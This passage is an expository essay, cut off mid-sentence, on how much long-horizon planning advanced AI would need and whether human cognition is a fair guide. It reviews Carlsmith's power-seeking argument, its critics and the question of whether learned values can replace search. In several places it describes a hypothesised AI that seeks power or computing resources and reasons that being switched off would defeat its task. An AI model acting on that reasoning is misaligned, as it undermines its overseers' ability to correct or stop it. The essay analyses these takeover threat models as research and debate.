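# How much long-horizon planning advanced AI needs, and whether human cognition is a valid guide

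## What planning is, and how learning can stand in for it

Planning is choosing actions by working out where different options would lead. A traveller plans when she pictures the traffic on two roads to the airport and takes the one she expects to be quieter. People reach many of their distant goals partly in this way, and many writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a very capable machine would too. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would need to plan, and about how much weight the human case deserves as evidence.

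The disagreement bears on a well-known argument that AI systems might seek power over people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives one of the most detailed versions. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of some objective, using a model of the world good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system can work out that more computing power would help it, or that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off. Carlsmith is open to versions of the argument that rely less on planning, but he finds it strongest when it rests on an expectation that something like planning will develop.

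His definition sets no minimum distance for the look-ahead, and he says explicitly that the objectives need not be long-term. Distance still matters to the argument because power usually brings benefits some time after a system acquires it. A system that looked only a step or two ahead, and had no other information about later steps, would have no reason to acquire power. But training can supply that information, which makes it hard to tell from a system's behaviour how far ahead it looks.

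### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "long-horizon", which writers use for three different quantities:

- task length, which is how long a task takes, usually in the time a skilled human would need;
- planning horizon, which is how many steps, or how much time, ahead a system looks when it chooses;
- goal horizon, which is how far in the future the outcomes lie that a system's behaviour serves.

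The length of a task, how far ahead a person looks while doing it, and how distant its goal is can each be long while the other two are short, as a gardener's afternoon shows. She spends four hours weeding, always pulling the nearest weed and aiming only to get that one out of the ground. The task is long, but her look-ahead and her goal extend only a few seconds. Then she needs a ladder from the back of a packed shed, and before touching anything she works out a dozen moves, starting with the mower and then the barrow. She looks many steps ahead, but she finishes the task and reaches its goal within two minutes. Last, she plants a walnut at the depth and in the month that her father always chose. This takes a minute and no forethought, but the goal is a tree twenty years away.

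The walnut example is the most likely to mislead. Her action serves a distant outcome well, but she is following a habit based on other people's experience and works nothing out herself. An observer would be wrong to infer that she looked twenty years ahead. The weeding example could lead to a similar mistake about machines, because a system that finishes a task of many hours may have chosen each step based only on its immediate situation.

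### Policies, models and stored values

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat, for example, has a very simple policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more formally, as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible next action. Every system that acts has a policy in this sense, whether or not it plans.

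A world model is internal information that lets a system predict what follows from a state and an action. Zhu notes that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and even policies, and adopts a broad definition that covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Planning needs a world model in the first, narrower sense, because comparing two courses of action requires predictions that depend on what the system does. A model that only continues a video from its earlier frames does not provide such predictions.

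Search means generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them before choosing one. A chess program that tries out thousands of continuations on an internal board is searching, with the rules of chess as its world model. Search takes a lot of computation. With thirty options at each move, there are about 24 million possible five-move sequences.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the standard account. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) along with a new state. It aims to maximize the total reward over the long run. Many methods learn a value function, which is a stored estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. In chess, it would give the chance of winning from each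 position.

Some reinforcement learning methods build a predictive model of the environment and use it to try out actions. Others, called model-free, learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without building an explicit model.

Amortisation means doing the heavy computation during training and storing the result, so that little remains to do when acting. A child who has learnt the multiplication tables has amortised a lot of adding. Control engineers have long been able to compute in advance or while acting, and Zhu compares the two approaches. Dynamic programming characterises the best policy through a value function, which the controller can then consult. Model predictive control works out a short plan at every step, carries out only the first action, and then solves the problem again with the latest information. A world model can be used in either approach. A system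 can consult it when choosing an action, or developers can use it beforehand to generate simulated experience from which a policy learns. A system trained this way may have gained its skill from many simulated futures, yet simulate none when it acts.

### Planning by a policy, and planning behind it

Carlsmith and one of his critics, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, ran into this ambiguity. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith then worked, asked outside readers to review his work. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* consists of Garfinkel's answers, with Carlsmith's replies inserted between the lines.

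Garfinkel thinks of planning as one way of improving a policy. A system simulates different ways of acting and adjusts its policy based on the results. Real experience can also improve a policy, so learning can produce any behaviour that planning can, given enough experience. If keeping the queen helps to win at chess, a program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without planning. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and Garfinkel says a version without any planning could match it given enough games. On his view, a system that plans need not act any more like an agent than one that cannot plan.

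Carlsmith replied that he is concerned with planning that the policy itself performs, wherever the policy came from. In particular, he cares whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions. A system trained purely on real-world experience might still work out a new plan for each new situation, and that system would worry him.

For example, two chess programs might both move their queen out of danger. One simulates the opponent's replies, finds that it would otherwise lose the queen, and moves it. The other moves it because it learned from millions of games that positions with an exposed queen tended to end in defeat. A spectator would see the same move, but only the first program is planning when it moves.

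Planning can be hard to tell apart from learned behavior. Carlsmith counted MuZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its game and uses it to choose moves, as a planner. He left open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, is one too. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not say how far it represents the long-term consequences of its moves. Garfinkel doubted that a network with fixed weights and no internal loops could plan at all, however large. Carlsmith saw no obstacle in principle, since such a network might run simulations while processing a single input.

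Carlsmith's own standard for planning is loose. He requires no particular algorithm, only something close enough to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes that one can predict the system's behaviour on that basis. The drawback is that in familiar surroundings, a well-trained habit meets this standard about as well as a real planner does. One can tell them apart when circumstances change, because only a planner with an up-to-date model responds to an opportunity that never arose in training.

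In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith also distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, and lists both as prerequisites for an AI to attempt a takeover. A language model may be able to write a good plan even though some other process produces its behaviour in a given case. Evidence that an AI can plan therefore supports only part of the argument.

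### Why looking one step ahead can be enough

Garfinkel's claim that learning can replace planning has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Write γ (gamma) for the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives on the next move counts in full, one that arrives on the move after that counts γ times as much, and in general a reward on the k-th move counts γᵏ⁻¹ times its face value. Write v∗(s) for the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s. The Bellman optimality equation, in the form that Sutton and Barto give it, is then

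v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

Here a ranges over the available actions, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. The sum runs over every possible next state and reward. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action.

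The equation has a striking consequence. Suppose an agent has the exact values and at every move takes the action that scores highest on the right-hand side. Suppose too, to keep the algebra short, that each action has a single certain result. From state s₀ the agent collects r₁ and arrives at s₁, so

v∗(s₀) = r₁ + γ v∗(s₁)

At s₁ it chooses by the same rule, which gives v∗(s₁) = r₂ + γ v∗(s₂). Substituting,

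v∗(s₀) = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² v∗(s₂)

After n moves the leftover term is γⁿ v∗(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects therefore equals v∗(s₀), the most any policy could get. The agent has behaved optimally over an unlimited future without looking past its next move. When outcomes are random, the same argument holds for averages.

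An agent can do without even the one-step search. If it stores a value for every action in every state, instead of one for each state, it only has to pick the action with the highest value. Sutton and Barto describe these stored action values as a cache of all the one-step searches. When the agent acts, it doesn't need to know what its actions lead to. It has a long goal horizon but a planning horizon of zero, and it uses no world model.

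### A corridor with two rewards

For example, suppose an agent stands in a corridor. Moving left once earns 1 point and ends the run. Moving right earns nothing for four moves, then 10 points on the fifth, which also ends the run. Once the agent has moved right, it cannot turn back. The discount rate is 0.9.

A planner that looks four moves ahead finds 1 point on the left and nothing on the right, so it goes left. A planner that looks five moves ahead also finds the 10 points on the right, values them at 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, and goes right. An agent that looks only one move ahead can make the same choice if it has exact stored values. One move into the corridor, the 10 points are four moves away, so the stored value there is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The agent discounts this to 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, the same value the five-move planner computed, and goes right because 6.56 is more than the 1 point on the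 left.

Looking further ahead can help an agent find a distant reward, but the discount rate determines how much that reward counts. In the corridor, a rate of 0.5 would make the 10 points worth only 10 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.63 from the agent's starting position, so the agent would go left however far it looked.

If someone removes the 10 points and tells the planner, it corrects its model, recalculates, and goes left on the next run. Without being told, it has to walk the corridor once and find it empty before it corrects its model and goes left from then on.

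The agent with stored values fares worse. Telling it that the prize has gone doesn't change its choice at the start of the corridor, which depends on the stored value of 7.29. Suppose it learns by replacing the value stored at each position, as it leaves, with the current result of its one-step calculation. The effect of losing the prize then spreads back through the stored values by one position per run.

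| Stored value at | Start | 1 move in | 2 moves in | 3 moves in | 4 moves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points in place | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| after 1 empty run | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 0 |
| after 2 empty runs | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0 | 0 |
| after 3 empty runs | 6.56 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after 4 empty runs | 6.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent turns left only on the fifth run. A rule that remembered the whole run and updated the values from the end backwards would need one empty run, while one that moved each value only part of the way would need more than four. Under any of these rules, the agent has to relearn its values from experience, because the values record the result of a calculation and not the facts that went into it.

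Stored values can therefore replace planning when the agent has plenty of experience and the world and the goal stay the same. If the designers had left the 10 points in place but now wanted the agent to avoid them, the stored values would have been just as wrong as after a change in the world.

Plentiful experience is itself a demanding condition. Sutton and Barto explain that computing exact values requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and a description of each state that includes everything in the past that matters to the future. Backgammon meets every condition except computing power. It has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that the calculation would take thousands of years on the fastest machines. Learning avoids this calculation by approximating the values, concentrating on situations that come up often. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon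 program, plays with exceptional skill but may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, because those positions never arise in games between experts.

Many systems combine planning and learning by searching a few moves ahead and then using stored estimates to score the positions at the edge of the search. In the corridor example, each move of look-ahead multiplies the effect of an error in a stored value by 0.9, so ten moves cut it to about a third. A rough value function and a modest search can compensate for each other's weaknesses. How much search a system needs then depends on how accurate its stored values are in the situations it meets.

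Carlsmith's reply to Garfinkel focused on situations for which no stored values exist. He gave two examples, which he called science-fictiony: arriving on a new planet and building a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline, and developing nanotechnology for the first time with limited time and resources. He found it hard to see how a system could do either without predicting the results of its actions and judging them against some criterion. In the same review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel granted that doing without planning would often be dramatically less efficient, because in many fields nobody could give a system enough real experience to make simulated experience unnecessary. They left open how much of the work people want from advanced AI is this unfamiliar, and how much resembles tasks the system has already done many times.

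## The view that human planning answers to limits AI does not share

One view of advanced AI is that people plan because they must often act in situations they have rarely met, whereas developers can put an AI system through similar situations millions of times before anyone relies on it. A driver who has taken the same road to work for ten years hardly thinks about the route, but in a strange city she has to study a map. If people plan mainly because they lack experience, a system with plenty of it might do the same work without planning, and human thinking would be a poor guide to what it needs.

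The argument combines claims from several authors, none of whom holds all of it. A psychologist describes human limits, and a philosopher explains why imagining outcomes helps a creature survive. A neuroscientist shows how little the genome can pass on, though he rejects the conclusion about AI. An essay on an internet forum extends the argument to neural networks.

### One life and one brain

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human intelligence to limited time, computation and communication. Even a long life holds less than a million hours of experience. People have to learn some things much sooner, because anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Each person also has one brain of fixed capacity and cannot copy its contents into someone else's. People get round both limits slowly, through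 language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals.

Developers can relax all of these limits for machines. AlphaGo learned from many lifetimes' worth of simulated Go. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that saying that much would take a person over 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Several machines can also gather experience at once and pool it in one system. Griffiths adds that being destroyed might not be so bad for an intelligent system that could transfer its data to another copy.

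His article is about human intelligence in general, and its account of planning complicates the argument. He writes that people break problems into subgoals because they don't have enough computation to plan the whole route. A system with enough computation could skip the subgoals and plan all the way to the end, so on this account, removing a human limit leads to more planning.

His example of the Rubik's cube suggests that a machine without human limits might plan more than people do, or less. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using memorised sequences and subgoals such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Researchers with a lot of computing power have shown that no position needs more than 20 moves. Finding such short solutions takes far more computation than following the booklet, but a machine that had already stored the solution it needed could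 look it up without planning.

Whether a system should think or rely on what it has stored depends on a trade-off that Griffiths expresses with rational metareasoning, a theory that treats thinking as something with a price. A rational reasoner chooses the computation c that maximizes

maxₐ Σₓ p_c(x | a) u(x) − cost(c)

Here p_c(x | a) is the probability that the reasoner, after doing computation c, assigns to outcome x if it takes action a, and u(x) is how good that outcome would be. The first term is the expected value of the best action the reasoner can find with computation c.

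Suppose a person's habit is worth 8 points and an hour of thought would find an action worth 9.5. If the effort of thinking takes away 2 points, she should follow the habit, because thinking would leave her with only 7.5. A machine with the same habit that loses only 0.1 points by doing the same thinking should think, since it ends up with 9.4. But if further training raises the value of the machine's habit to 9.45, it should follow the habit too. The argument about human limits works only where training reduces the benefit of planning by more than easier computation increases it, and Griffiths does not claim that it does.

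### Errors that cost nothing

Planning can also help humans avoid fatal errors by letting them imagine an action before taking it, a use that has little to do with scarce data. Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), used this idea to classify creatures by how efficiently they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour fails. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward, which works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures test possible actions internally and rule out the worst before trying any. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead."

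Testing actions internally requires what Dennett calls an inner environment, which must contain a lot of information about the outer one. The effort is worthwhile because real trials are dangerous. A climber cannot safely learn by trial and error which ledges will hold her weight, but a program can fail a million times in simulation without harm. Where developers have an accurate simulator, learning by trial and error (Dennett's Skinnerian method) becomes almost as safe as testing actions internally first (his Popperian method).

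Dennett illustrates his point with flight simulators, where pilots learn which moves to make in which crises without risking their lives. A pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure fifty times may not need to imagine anything before making the practised moves in a real one. Dennett adds that pilots who had only read a book about such crises would be Popperian too, since they would also arrive in the cockpit with information that rules out bad moves.

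Even animals can rule out bad moves without picturing the results. Dennett suggests that nausea, vertigo or fear at the thought of an action can filter it out. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he discusses the Garcia effect, in which a rat learns from a single experience to avoid a smell it associates with harm. He calls this mechanism a simple substitute for a more comprehending model, and warns that it is easy to trick because the rat relies so mindlessly on the smell. He also describes his types of creature as caricatures, with real animals falling between them. Training could give an AI similar stored aversions, but they would mislead it whenever the warning sign did not match the actual danger.

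### What fits in a genome

Humans and AI also differ in what each generation can inherit. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) compares the size of the human genome with that of the brain it builds. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and can hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Identifying one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. At two bits per nucleotide, that is about 600,000 times what the genome can store. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome could specify every one.

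Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The human genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them, and he suggests that this limit may favour generic rules that work across many tasks. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. A supporter of the view could add that evolution would then favour planning, because it is a compact general procedure that lets a brain produce suitable behaviour in many different situations.

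That last inference is weaker than the arithmetic behind it. A genome that cannot specify every neural connection can still encode a lot of behaviour, and Zador's main thesis is that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, spiders hatch ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species.

Zador later worked on an experimental test of how much a small genome can carry. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a network with about 2,000 parameters, which represented the genome, to generate the large network's connection strengths. A large network with these generated strengths classified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, against about 98% for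 a fully trained one.

The compression preserved a specific skill, but the evidence that it produced a general one was mixed. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved the digit network to pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network starting from scratch. In a harder task with colour photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. The early layers of that network helped when the researchers reused them to read house numbers, but the last layers hindered it. These tasks all involve sorting pictures, so they do not show whether a tight bottleneck favours planning.

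The genome also limits only what a baby starts with. A reader commenting on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published conversation, raised the possibility that the genome builds a powerful learning algorithm, which then trains the brain over a lifetime. If so, an adult brain could contain far more than the genome that built it, including many habits. The brain has room for them, since Zador's figure of 10¹⁴ connections is over 500 times the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, although a connection and a parameter are not strictly comparable. But people do not get enough experience to fill all that space with ready answers.

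People also cannot copy what they have learned directly into another brain. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in other species, whatever each generation has learned is lost when it dies, so only changes to the genome carry over. Culture lets people pass on some of what they know, but each person still has to learn it afresh. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, and when they train it for a new task they usually start from all or most of its existing connections, as Zador notes. This difference seems a sounder basis for the argument than storage capacity.

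Zador himself thinks that a machine able to do what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles. An aeroplane outflies a bird in many ways, he says, but cannot swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He argues that the tasks people want an intelligent machine to do are fitted just as closely to human abilities. When he wrote this in 2019, he could say that no artificial network approached a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since changed that without copying the cortex, so his prediction is less convincing for language than for physical skills.

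### Short programs and fixed budgets

Even if evolution favoured planning because it is compact, neural network training might not, and Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that it does not. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. Vendrov was responding to another paper. *Risks from Learned Optimization* claims that training tends to favour simple algorithms, and that search is a simple way to get complicated behaviour. Search is simple in this sense because a network that searched for good actions would not have to store each one.

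Vendrov replies that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. The usual measure of a program's complexity is its description length, the length of the shortest program that does the job. It ignores how long that program takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

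Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. According to Vendrov, the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually a search with a simple objective. In deep learning, the developer instead fixes the amount of computation, and training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov's example is a limit of 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

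When computation and memory are fixed, search uses up resources that could have run a better policy. By Vendrov's figures, a network has 5 billion operations for each decision. If predicting and scoring one line of play took 100 million operations, the network could examine only 50 of the roughly 24 million five-move lines in chess, with nothing left for anything else. A network that spent the same operations on recognising the position and recalling what tends to work there might well choose better. Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for this disadvantage. He expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, though he admits that nobody really knows what kind of program it produces in realistic settings.

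*Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes information through each layer only once per prediction. To use a routine for judging positions six times in a row, the network would have to learn it separately in six places, so search would also lose much of its advantage in compactness.

Vendrov's argument covers only search, and gradient descent might still favour control, in which a system compares the current state with a desired one and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does. Control can be hierarchical, with higher levels setting targets for lower ones, and it can involve goals and internal representations of outcomes. He also expects search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. If no pattern carries over from one maze to the next, there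 are no shortcuts to learn, so search has little or no disadvantage. He accepts that the genomic bottleneck pushed evolution towards compact programs, and says that future training methods might include a similar bottleneck, for instance if limited bandwidth restricted what many machines could send each other.

### Steam engines without search

One reader of Vendrov's essay thought he made too much of the genomic bottleneck. To this reader, search seemed so central to human abilities that people could hardly have succeeded without it, whatever the size of their genome. The reader also complained that Vendrov never described the alternative, and thought anyone who argues against search should describe an algorithm that could match human abilities without it.

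Vendrov answered that individual cleverness does not set humans apart from other species. He finds it more plausible that humans succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. He conceded that he had only vaguely suggested hierarchical control as the missing algorithm, and offered AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, as a likely example of superhuman strategy without search.

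The reader accepted that culture matters but was not persuaded, because people built steam engines without first breeding generations of better steam-engine builders. The reader thought a bundle of heuristics could do that only after long trial and error had supplied the right ones. This is the better argument, because knowledge has to come from somewhere before a culture can pass it on. Vendrov's answer explains how a person today can build an engine from other people's discoveries, but not how the discoverers chose what to try. The reader hasn't shown that they did it by search either, since a culture can also accumulate small changes that nobody thought through.

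The two eventually agreed that they probably meant different things by search. In another exchange below the essay, Vendrov said that human problem solvers might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, which he called "not very search-like". By that standard, much of human planning isn't search. The traveller choosing between two roads to the airport is planning, but she evaluates only two options. Vendrov's argument therefore counts much more against networks that examine huge numbers of options than against ones that work out where a few promising options lead. John Wentworth, one of the researchers he was answering, replied that general-purpose shortcuts can let search use far less computation.

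### More than fifty steps

Vendrov's budget also covers only a single pass through a network, and many current systems use far more than one. A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, making a new pass for each token. At 50 serial steps per pass, a text of 10,000 tokens allows up to 500,000 steps, and the text serves as extra memory. The constraint that *Searching for Search* identified is also weaker here, because every pass uses the same parameters, so a routine the network has learned once can run again at every token.

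Search still takes computation under these conditions, and a model might use the extra steps for something else. But the model no longer has a fixed limit that lets it consider only a handful of candidates. It can write more for a hard problem and less for an easy one, which is the trade-off in Griffiths's formula. Vendrov's argument still applies within each pass, where the number of serial steps remains limited, but it gives much less reason to expect that the whole system, including the text it writes, will not plan.

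### Where experience stays scarce

The other weak point is the supply of experience. Developers can generate games of Go as fast as their computers allow, but many useful tasks take place in real time. Suppose a task takes a month and only the final result shows whether the system did well. A developer who starts 1,000 copies at the start of each month collects 12,000 attempts a year, but gets only twelve chances to improve the system from the results. If the task is to run a company, she also needs 1,000 companies, and she cannot reset one that has gone bankrupt. Feedback during the task would help, and so would an accurate simulator, but building one may require the knowledge that the system was supposed to gain.

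Griffiths acknowledges that machines sometimes face human limits. Data is scarce in sciences such as particle physics and cosmology, and software that adapts to individual users has to learn quickly or those users may give up on it. Most machines don't face all the human limits at once, because engineers can usually give them a narrower job or outside support. His exception is a space probe, which must act on its own with little power and slow communication. He expects such a machine to resemble people in some ways, but he does not say that planning would be one of them.

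Developers can prepare a system for scarce data through metalearning, which means training it on many tasks with only a few examples of each so that it learns to learn quickly. Griffiths compares the training across tasks to evolution and the learning within each task to a lifetime, and notes that the method makes sense only when data on each task is limited. A developer who uses it therefore reintroduces one of the limits humans face. Whether the system then needs to plan depends on how similar the new tasks are to the old ones. Negotiating with a new supplier may resemble earlier negotiations closely enough for practised habits to work with small adjustments. Getting a new kind of factory running may be closer to Vendrov's random mazes, where the system has no earlier route to recall and has to work one out.

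## The view that long plans pay little and short-horizon AI is enough

Even a system that has to work out a new route may gain little from planning all of it in advance. The manager of a new factory can usefully plan next week's deliveries, but what the factory should make in its eighth year depends on prices, rivals and laws that nobody can foresee. Writing about AI risk in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to overtake people in many technical fields, including software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and granted that someone might build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. But because of this kind of uncertainty, they doubted that such an AI would have much of an advantage over people with good short-term AI to help them.

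### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover, over a long time and among many other agents. Maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week are short-term goals.

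The bridge has to stand for many years, but engineers can test its design before anyone builds it. Nobody can confidently check a ten-year company strategy until the company has carried it out. One reader of the essay objected that scientists also pursue long-term goals. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture in mathematics long before Grigori Perelman turned that outline into a proof. Many companies, meanwhile, care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. The objection is a fair criticism of how the essay sorts professions, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between work that can be checked early and work that can only be checked late.

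Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from people only under two conditions. Some powerful AI must have long-term goals, and there must be several key fields in which only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. The second condition matters because a rogue AI would face people who could use every short-term AI then available. Barak and Edelman spend most of the essay arguing against this condition.

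Barak and Edelman compare two ways AI could help run a company. An AI advisor might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human boss could understand the reason and check the result. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that made no measurable progress along the way. Its only explanation might be an enormous tree of moves and replies, like a chess program's explanation for sacrificing its queen. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would follow such a strategy blindly, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

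### How far ahead extra skill helps

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that cognitive skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. Elaborate computer models are much better than simple rules at predicting the next few days' weather. Further ahead, their forecasts drift towards the seasonal average, and their advantage over simply quoting that average shrinks. Barak and Edelman also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules do well enough on the easy ones and no method does well on the hardest.

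If the errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the error in the starting measurements keeps the forecast useful for only two more days. Gaining 20 days means halving the error ten times, which requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. Barak and Edelman think that small differences at the start matter in a similar way in economies and wars, though they do not claim that these are chaotic in the full mathematical sense.

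Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that they had misapplied chaos theory. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if its possible states are bounded, because it then settles into a fixed distribution, as daily weather settles into a climate. Wealth and technology have no bounds that matter yet, and both have grown for a long time. She concluded that AI therefore has plenty of room to plan better than people over long periods.

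Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and noise. In his view, a fairly simple rule, such as a growth trend, captures the predictable part best. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple ones account for most of the accuracy in the long run. Kosoy objected that slow and fast processes run side by side, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

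Barak's answer works better for forecasters than for anyone trying to change the outcome. Extending a trend line may predict a country's output in ten years as well as any machine could, but a company can't use it to work out how to win a larger share of that output. The company also doesn't need to foresee every detail, because plans that keep options open can survive a lot of uncertainty. A driver crossing a continent cannot predict the traffic on the fourth day, but she will very probably arrive, because she carries money, a map and a spare tyre. Acquiring resources is one way to keep options open, which is why Carlsmith worries about it. But plans like the driver's are simple, and Barak and Edelman could reply that people with good short-term tools would think of them too.

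### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also argue that if long-term strategy rewarded the ability to process information, the heads of companies and countries should come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above average. As evidence, they use figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests for men.

| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
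|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on tests of cognitive ability than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that leadership depends less on this ability. They find it implausible that companies are choosing badly and would do better with cleverer bosses, given how much companies pay the ones they have.

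Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called this the weakest part of the essay. Running a company draws on experience and on several abilities that are only partly correlated, and boards are imperfect judges of talent. The best chief executives therefore need not have the highest test scores, even if ability matters a great deal. If anything, he thought, their high pay suggested that it does. The table partly supports him, since scores rise steadily with company size. Another commenter pointed to *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data and finds that cognitive ability rises with both company assets and pay, although the effect is not very large.

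The scores do show that companies don't pick their leaders by test results alone. They are much weaker evidence about long-term planning, because a job title is a poor measure of how far ahead someone plans. The scores also cover only humans, and the gap between the average doctor and the average head of a large company is about a third of a standard deviation. Nobody can tell from a gap that small what a system far outside the human range would achieve.

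### When looking less far gives better decisions

The closest formal result to the essay's claim concerns agents that plan with a faulty model of the world. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that looking further ahead can make such agents' decisions worse, even though it takes more computation.

Suppose an agent can either take 1 point now or enter a hall and open one of ten doors. Nine of the doors give 10 points 5% of the time and otherwise nothing, so each is worth 0.5 points on average. The tenth gives 10 points 15% of the time, so it is worth 1.5. An agent that looks one move ahead takes the 1 point, because entering the hall gives no points itself. An agent that looks two moves ahead and knows the odds opens the tenth door, which earns it 0.5 points more on average.

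Now suppose the agent doesn't know the odds. It has opened each door once and assumes that whatever happened then will always happen. There is a 46% chance that at least one door paid out. If so, the agent enters the hall expecting 10 points and opens a door that paid, choosing at random if there were several. About three times in four, that door is one of the nine poor ones. Averaged over all possible results of the earlier visits, the agent earns 0.89 points, less than the agent that never considered the doors, because looking further ahead gave it ten more chances to mistake luck for a good option.

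Statisticians call this overfitting, or fitting a choice to accidents in the data. Jiang and colleagues measured how a longer horizon increases the risk. They distinguish γₑ, the discount rate used to evaluate the agent's results, from γ, the rate the agent uses when planning. An agent that plans with rate γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When γ is zero, the same policy is best whatever the agent believes about where its actions lead, provided there are no ties. As γ approaches 1, many more policies can look best under some belief, so an agent with little data has more ways to choose wrongly. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can look best.

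They then proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent loses no more than

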